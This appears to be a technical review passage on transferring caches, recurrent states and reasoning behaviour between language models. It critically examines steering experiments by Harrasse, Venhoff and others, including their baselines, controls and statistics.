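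The maps' fit to the training text did not predict which transfers would work. Across twelve transfers (six pairs in both directions), the correlation between the fit for keys and the accuracy retained on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how passages continue, was −0.20. A key affects the model only through its match with the queries. If all queries point along the first coordinate, even a large error in the second has no effect. Heo and colleagues therefore compared attention's output from the translated cache with its output from the real one. This similarity correlated with retained accuracy at 0.57, although with only twelve transfers the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 0.86.

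For the two pairs where linear maps failed, small neural networks fitted to the same targets worked much better. Retained accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 59 to 96 per cent for Ministral 8B → 14B and from 68 to 92 per cent for 3B → 14B. The donor's cache therefore contained the information, but in a form that the linear maps could not translate reliably.

### Handing over a recurrent state

Some recent language models combine attention with recurrent layers, so their memory consists of a cache and a recurrent state. *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) transferred both from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B. Three quarters of each model's layers are recurrent. The smaller model read 4,096 tokens of a book. The larger model received the smaller model's memory and one further token, then predicted the next 64 tokens without having read the earlier text. The table gives the larger model's average prediction loss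 on 64 books.

| Memory given to the 9B model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Its own, from reading the text | 2.161 |
| None | 3.246 |
| Translated cache only | 3.115 |
| Translated cache and translated recurrent state | 2.368 |
| Translated cache and copied recurrent state | 2.291 |
| Everything translated, from the wrong book | 3.316 |

The translated cache alone provides 12 per cent of the benefit of having read the text, and adding a copy of the recurrent state raises this to 88 per cent. The difference may exaggerate the importance of the recurrent state, because a model never naturally has a full cache and an empty recurrent state. In the shuffled-donor control (last row), a memory from the wrong book is worse than none, so the benefit comes from the content of the text.

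Surprisingly, copying the recurrent state without any map worked better than translating it. The two models' recurrent states have the same shape, but that does not explain why their coordinates would agree. Perhaps the models' training was linked in some way. On validation data, the learned map for the recurrent matrices came closer to the recipient's natural states than the plain copy did, so this is another case in which a closer fit did not make the transplant work better.

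In a second experiment on 64 web texts, Villani added a small correction, trained to make the 9B model's predictions from the 4B model's memory match its predictions after processing the text itself. The correction lowered the loss from 2.018 to 1.989, compared with 1.913 for a 9B model that had processed the text and 2.042 for the 4B model continuing alone. The larger model thus predicted the text better from the smaller model's memory than the smaller model did. These results cover only one pair of models, transfer in one direction, and prediction of existing text, so they do not show that the 9B model would write or reason normally from a transplanted memory.

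### A close match that the recipient could not use

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to transfer intermediate reasoning from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Both models read a passage and a question whose answer required combining several facts. A linear map translated the small model's states at layer 8 into the large model's coordinates at layer 16. The fit looked excellent, with a cosine of 0.97 between translated and natural states and an R² of 0.88. The researchers counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

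| State at layer 16 of the larger model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own, written back | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the translated state | 4.9% |
| Translated state | 0.3% |
| Translated state, rescaled to natural length | 0.8% |
| Translated state from another question | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of natural length | 0.0% |

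The self-swap worked, so the code was probably sound. The map was trained on states scaled to length one, so the translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length hardly helped. Zhang and Xin conclude that a translated state can match closely and still be unusable.

A high cosine also doesn't show that a map transfers what is specific to a question. If every state consists of a large common part and a small specific one, such as (10, 1) for one question and (10, −1) for another, a map that always returns (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with both but transfers nothing specific to either. The R² is stronger evidence, but the missing 12 per cent of the variance may include the directions that later layers use. Zhang and Xin argue that the right question's states carry a specific signal, citing the damage done by states from another question. The table doesn't support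 this, since 0.8 and 0.5 per cent amount to about three and two right answers.

The failure to improve on the baseline is weak evidence against transfer, because the larger model could hardly do the task. In an audit of 65 outputs that a looser measure had counted as correct, only five answered the question, all from a condition in which the small model passed on its information as text. The donor also had nothing that the recipient lacked, since both were given the same passage and the donor was the weaker model. Villani's design avoids this problem by giving the text only to the donor, so any information the recipient has about it must have come through the transplant.

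## Transplanting an inferred reasoning policy into a base model

Harrasse and colleagues steer the base model while it writes a solution, using the switching model they fitted to a reasoning model's traces. At regular intervals, an algorithm computes a direction from the fitted regimes and pushes the base model's state along it. They call this policy transplantation, though it transplants neither activations nor weights.

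In the paper, Harrasse and colleagues use "policy" to mean only the way the regimes follow one another, and do not assume that any particular component contains the policy. Martian, the company where three of the researchers work, does ask whether fine-tuning creates isolable components that control when the model verifies or backtracks, in its description of the project's code repository, *Reasoning Policy Controllers in Fine-Tuned Models*.

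### From a fitted rule to a push on the state

The algorithm runs every 20 generated tokens, at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. It reads the base model's state h and goes through these steps:

1. Encode: standardise h with the reasoning model's mean and standard deviation, and pass it through the encoder trained on the reasoning model. This gives the compressed state z.
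2. Find the regime: choose the regime s whose average compressed state is nearest to z. (The usual labelling method needs the complete trace, which does not exist yet.)
3. Choose a target: take the most likely successor, k\* = argmax T(s, k), where T is the reasoning model's transition matrix.
4. Predict the next state by averaging over the regimes: μ = Σ T(s, k)(Aₖz + bₖ).
5. Tilt the probabilities towards the target: multiply T(s, k\*) by e^β, with β = 8, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Averaging with these new probabilities gives a second prediction, μ′.
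6. Decode: multiply the difference Δz = μ′ − μ by a learned matrix, which gives a vector u in the base model's coordinates.
7. Push: add α · (u/‖u‖) · min(1, 0.1‖h‖) to h, with α = 8.

Harrasse and colleagues call the tilt "KL-regularized" because it balances favouring the target against staying close to the original probabilities. With β = 8, the tilt strongly favours the target. It multiplies the target's odds by e⁸, or about 2,981, so any target that starts with a probability of at least 0.5 ends up above 0.999.

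In the invented word-problem trace, the "calculating" regime has the rule 0.5z + 4 and the "checking" regime has the rule 0.5z. Suppose z is 4 and the nearest regime is "calculating", which continues with a probability of 0.8. The two rules predict 6 and 2, so μ is 0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 2 = 5.2. The target is again "calculating", so the tilt raises its probability to 0.9999 and μ′ is almost exactly 6. The difference of 0.8 becomes a vector, and the last step sets its length to 8 if h has a length of 10 or more.

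### Six results on problems the base model had failed

To find hard problems, Harrasse and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem from the base model and kept the problems on which all eight were wrong. They then sampled eight answers to each of these from the steered model and measured pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The last column of the table is recomputed and gives the success rate per answer that would produce the same pass@8 if every problem had the same rate.

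| Base model | Problem set | Hard problems | Pass@8, steered | Equivalent success rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 0.60 | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 0.24 | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 0.22 | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 0.46 | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 0.28 | 4.0% |

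The unsteered model scores 0.00 in every row, which the paper notes is true by construction. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that steering towards the reasoning model's transitions "can causally alter downstream reasoning" without changing the weights. They present the experiment as causal validation rather than a practical method, since anyone with the reasoning model would use it instead.

The six rows cover 255 of the paper's 444 hard problems. The paper reports no results for Qwen2.5-14B on any set, for Llama-3.1-8B on SVAMP, or for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MMLU-Pro. The 0.33 can't come from a single run on 50 problems, because solving 16 gives 0.32 and solving 17 gives 0.34, yet the paper mentions no repeated runs.

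### What eight fresh attempts would achieve without steering

A model may be able to solve a problem that it has failed eight times. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the probability that all eight answers are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 0.66, so the problem will probably enter the hard set. The same model has a 0.34 probability of solving it at least once in eight new attempts. Even at a success rate of 31 per cent, eight failures in a row happen about one time in twenty.

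This is regression to the mean. Problems selected for bad results include some that are hard and some on which the model was unlucky, and the bad luck does not repeat. The researchers took the zeros in the paper's baseline from the same answers they used to select the problems, and they report no new run without steering.

The unsteered model's expected score on a fresh run depends on how its success rates were distributed across all the problems before selection. Suppose every rate from 0 to 1 is equally common. The model then has a 1/9 chance of failing a random problem eight times in a row, and a 1/17 chance of failing it sixteen times. Of the problems it failed on the first eight attempts, it should therefore fail (1/17)/(1/9) = 9/17 on the next eight too. Its expected pass@8 is 8/17, or 0.47, which is higher than five of the six steered results. The sixth, 30 problems out of 50, has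 a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.74, which includes 0.47.

The true distribution of success rates is unknown, and other assumptions give very different expected scores. If the rates follow an arcsine distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, the expected score is 0.29. If half the problems are impossible for the model and the rates for the rest are spread evenly, it is only 0.05, and most of the reported gains would be real. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but eight more unsteered answers to each of the 255 problems, about 2,000 in total, would be.

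The baseline is even harder to predict on multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and eight independent random guesses among ten options include the right one 57 per cent of the time. A model's answers are not independent guesses, because it often prefers the same wrong option, but a pass@8 of 0.28 does not require any reasoning.

Harrasse and colleagues used the same hard problems to test PrefixGuard, which runs on the reasoning models without changing their states. It scores the beginnings of several solutions, partly by how much time they spend in regimes associated with wrong answers, and continues the most promising one. It did better than self-consistency, a vote among sampled answers, in 11 of 12 settings, and by 4.5 percentage points on average across all 12. This suggests that the regimes help predict success, although the score has other components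 and the paper does not isolate the regimes' contribution. Because PrefixGuard leaves the models' states unchanged, the result does not show that their reasoning depends on the regimes.

In the PrefixGuard results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the steered base model reached 60 per cent. The reasoning model whose policy was supposed to improve it had a right answer in its pool of candidate solutions for only 44.3 per cent of problems. The two figures may rest on different numbers of attempts, and the reasoning model's pool did better in the other five settings. But the largest gain in the table occurred in the one setting where the reasoning model did worse than the steered base model, which is easier to explain if many of those problems were never very hard for the base model.

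### What the push can change

Even if a fresh baseline were close to zero, the algorithm might not be transferring a policy, because three of its steps do something different from what its name suggests.

In the third step, the most likely successor is usually the regime the model is already in. At the two layers used for the transplant, the reasoning models' average chance of staying in a regime was between 0.75 and 0.86 across the six settings. A regime with a chance above 0.5 is its own most likely successor, and an average of 0.75 requires at least half of the regimes to reach 0.5. In the example, a real reasoning model would calculate for five sentences on average and then start to check, but the algorithm keeps selecting "calculating" and pushes towards "checking" only after the base model has begun to check by itself.

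The algorithm therefore mostly transplants a tendency to stay in the current regime. The reasoning model's own traces leave a regime in 14 to 25 per cent of steps, and one would expect a reasoning policy to get the timing of those changes right. Persistence also doesn't consistently distinguish reasoning models from base models, since the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was already more persistent than its reasoning counterpart on MATH-500. Sampling the next regime from T, instead of always taking the most likely one, would be closer to the fitted model.

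The last step gives the push a fixed size. If "calculating" continued with a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the two predictions in the example would differ by only 0.04 instead of 0.8. Because the algorithm divides by ‖u‖, the push has a length of 8 in both cases, even when the fitted model predicts that almost nothing needs to change.

Harrasse and colleagues describe the push as bounded relative to the length of the state, but the bound is loose. It takes effect only when ‖h‖ is below 10, and even then the push can be 80 per cent as long as the state. For a state of length 100, the push is 8 per cent of the length, and for one of length 400 it is 2 per cent. The paper does not report the actual lengths, so it is hard to tell how large the push is relative to the state.

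With the size fixed, the fitted dynamics determine only the direction. In the example, that direction is the same whenever the nearest regime is "calculating" and the opposite whenever it is "checking", so the algorithm only adds or subtracts one constant vector. With more regimes and different matrices Aₖ, the direction also depends on z, but the method still resembles ordinary steering with roughly one vector per regime. It could work even if the fitted rules were badly wrong about how the state changes over time.

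The choice of layer is the most serious limitation. Layers are numbered from zero, so layers 27 and 31 are the last layers of the two models, and their output is used only to compute the next token's scores. Assuming the intervention changes the layer's output, as a forward hook normally does, it happens after every layer has stored its keys and values for the current token, so the altered state has no direct effect on later tokens. The push therefore directly changes the probabilities of only one token in every twenty. It can influence later steps only if it causes the model to sample a different token.

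Changing a single token, such as replacing a full stop with "But", can send a solution in another direction. However, the base model's internal state is then responding to a changed text, as it would if somebody had typed the word. This is very different from installing the reasoning model's dynamics in the base model's residual stream. Harrasse and colleagues themselves avoid the final layers when choosing their main layer, on the grounds that the output distribution dominates the states there.

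The fit and its use also differ in smaller ways. The fitted rules describe steps from the end of one sentence to the end of the next, but the algorithm reads the twentieth token, whether or not it ends a sentence. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that they don't analyse individual tokens because these lack the context to show which mode of reasoning is active. The second step always returns a regime, even if the base model's state is far from anything the reasoning model produces. Finally, μ and μ′ are both predictions of the next state, but the algorithm adds their difference to the present one.

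### Comparisons that are missing

Besides the fresh baseline, the paper reports none of the controls that would connect an improvement to the fitted dynamics:

- Random directions of length 8, added at the same tokens, would show whether the direction matters at all.
- A wrong target, such as the least likely successor, would show whether the transition matrix matters.
- Dynamics fitted to the base model would show whether anything specific to the reasoning model matters.
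- The compressed state at the end of the next sentence would show whether the base model goes where the fitted rule predicts.

Problems that the base model already solves are also missing. They matter because pass@8 can rise even when a disturbance makes a model worse. Suppose a model always solves five out of ten problems and never solves the other five. Its average accuracy and its pass@8 are both 50 per cent. If a disturbance gives it a 40 per cent chance on every problem, its accuracy falls to 40 per cent but its pass@8 rises to 98 per cent. A hard set would include only the five problems the model used to fail, so the results would show improvement and no loss.

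### Steering a base model when a reasoning model disagrees with it

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) attempted a similar transfer with more controls. To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only when to use those it already has, they built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model determines when to steer it.

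They first sorted the sentences of the reasoning model's traces into categories. They averaged the token states within each sentence and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. A separate language model then described the resulting features, for instance as applying known formulas or stating intermediate results. Each reasoning model had 5 to 15 categories.

Next they trained one steering vector per category in the base model, at about 37 per cent of its depth. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model, looked for tokens where the two models would have continued differently, and adjusted the vectors until the base model predicted the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly each vector is applied.

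To solve a new problem, both models read the same text. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's state determines the category, and the base model receives the corresponding vector and writes the next token. The score, called recovery, is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes.

These are the results for five of the nine pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. The distilled models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

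| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K accuracy: base / hybrid / reasoning | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7% | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8% | −3% | 6% |
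| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3% | −3% | 1% |

The four pairs with reinforcement learning recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gap across three benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent for the four distilled pairs, which matches the average for the first two benchmarks, but the average for all three is 8.5 per cent. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation installs new ones. But they acknowledge that their training method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

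The last two rows are the same pairs that Harrasse and colleagues used in their transplant. Their hybrid recovered practically nothing, even though a reasoning model monitored every token, the vectors were trained for the purpose, and 12 to 18 per cent of tokens were steered in a layer whose output many later layers could use. This makes it less likely that steering every twentieth token in the last layer transfers the policy of the same reasoning models.

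The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy with one answer per problem on whole benchmarks. A success rate of 5 or 10 per cent on a few hard problems would barely change that accuracy. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes regimes persistent because it rewards strategies that a model follows through. However, the donors in their transplant learned by imitation, which is in tension with that theory.

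Venhoff and colleagues removed the ingredients of their method one at a time, for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The figures are averages over GSM8K and MATH-500:

| What the hybrid used | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Everything | about 77% for both models |
| A random category at each steered token | 20 to 28% |
| Random vectors of equal length | −28% and −13% |
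| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random token positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

The random vectors show that disturbance alone does harm. The random categories show that the hybrid's choice of vector matters, although any trained vector provides between a quarter and a third of the full effect. The same kind of comparison would show whether the choice of regime matters in policy transplantation. The controls cover only pairs in which the transfer worked, so they don't explain why it failed for the distilled models.

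The hybrid's weakness is that the reasoning model is present throughout and may have worked out the answer. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors at a few tokens can't carry enough information to dictate solutions, but the steering is not sparse enough to rule this out. Choosing among 15 categories conveys up to 3.9 bits, so 35 steered tokens in a 500-token solution could convey more than 130 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only 10. Nothing suggests that the categories encode answers in this way, since the vectors are the same for all problems. Policy transplantation still has the advantage here, because it needs only the fitted model, not the reasoning model, while the base model is writing.

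### A backtracking direction, and the effect of plain noise

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* reports a more limited transfer, of one behaviour in one pair of models, again Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. A direction found in the base model makes the reasoning model backtrack. To compute it from 300 reasoning traces, the researchers averaged the base model's layer 10 states over tokens shortly before backtracking, then subtracted the average over all the traces. Tokens 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking began worked best, and these were usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

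The direction computed from the base model's states and the one computed from the reasoning model's states on the same text have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both induce backtracking about equally well in the reasoning model. Neither makes the base model backtrack, so that failure is not explained by using a direction computed from the base model.

The researchers measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". A vector could raise this share by making those words more likely, without any decision to backtrack. To check for this, they multiplied the vector by the model's output weights, which shows how much it would directly raise each token's score. The layer-10 vector from the base model did not favour the backtracking words. Vectors from late layers did, but were less effective at steering.

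The same check would suit policy transplantation well, because a push at the last layer can act only by raising and lowering the scores of tokens. Listing the tokens that gain most in each regime would show whether the push promotes words such as "therefore" or "check", a new line, or nothing recognisable.

The researchers also tried adding five baselines to the reasoning model's states: the average state, random noise, a scaled copy of the state itself, and directions taken from sentences of deduction and of problem set-up. The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect than any of them, but random noise also noticeably raised the share of "wait". With noise added, the text remained coherent and the model seemed to backtrack more often. The researchers don't explain why.

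This effect of noise is a reason for caution about any transfer of reasoning behaviour. A model that stops to reconsider more often will sometimes correct a mistake, whatever made it stop. If random perturbations had the same effect in a base model, they could help it solve some of the hard problems without carrying any information about a reasoning model.

The direction also poorly describes what the reasoning model does without intervention. It was present in the states for much of the text, including passages without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Intervening with the direction worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and they present their result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model.
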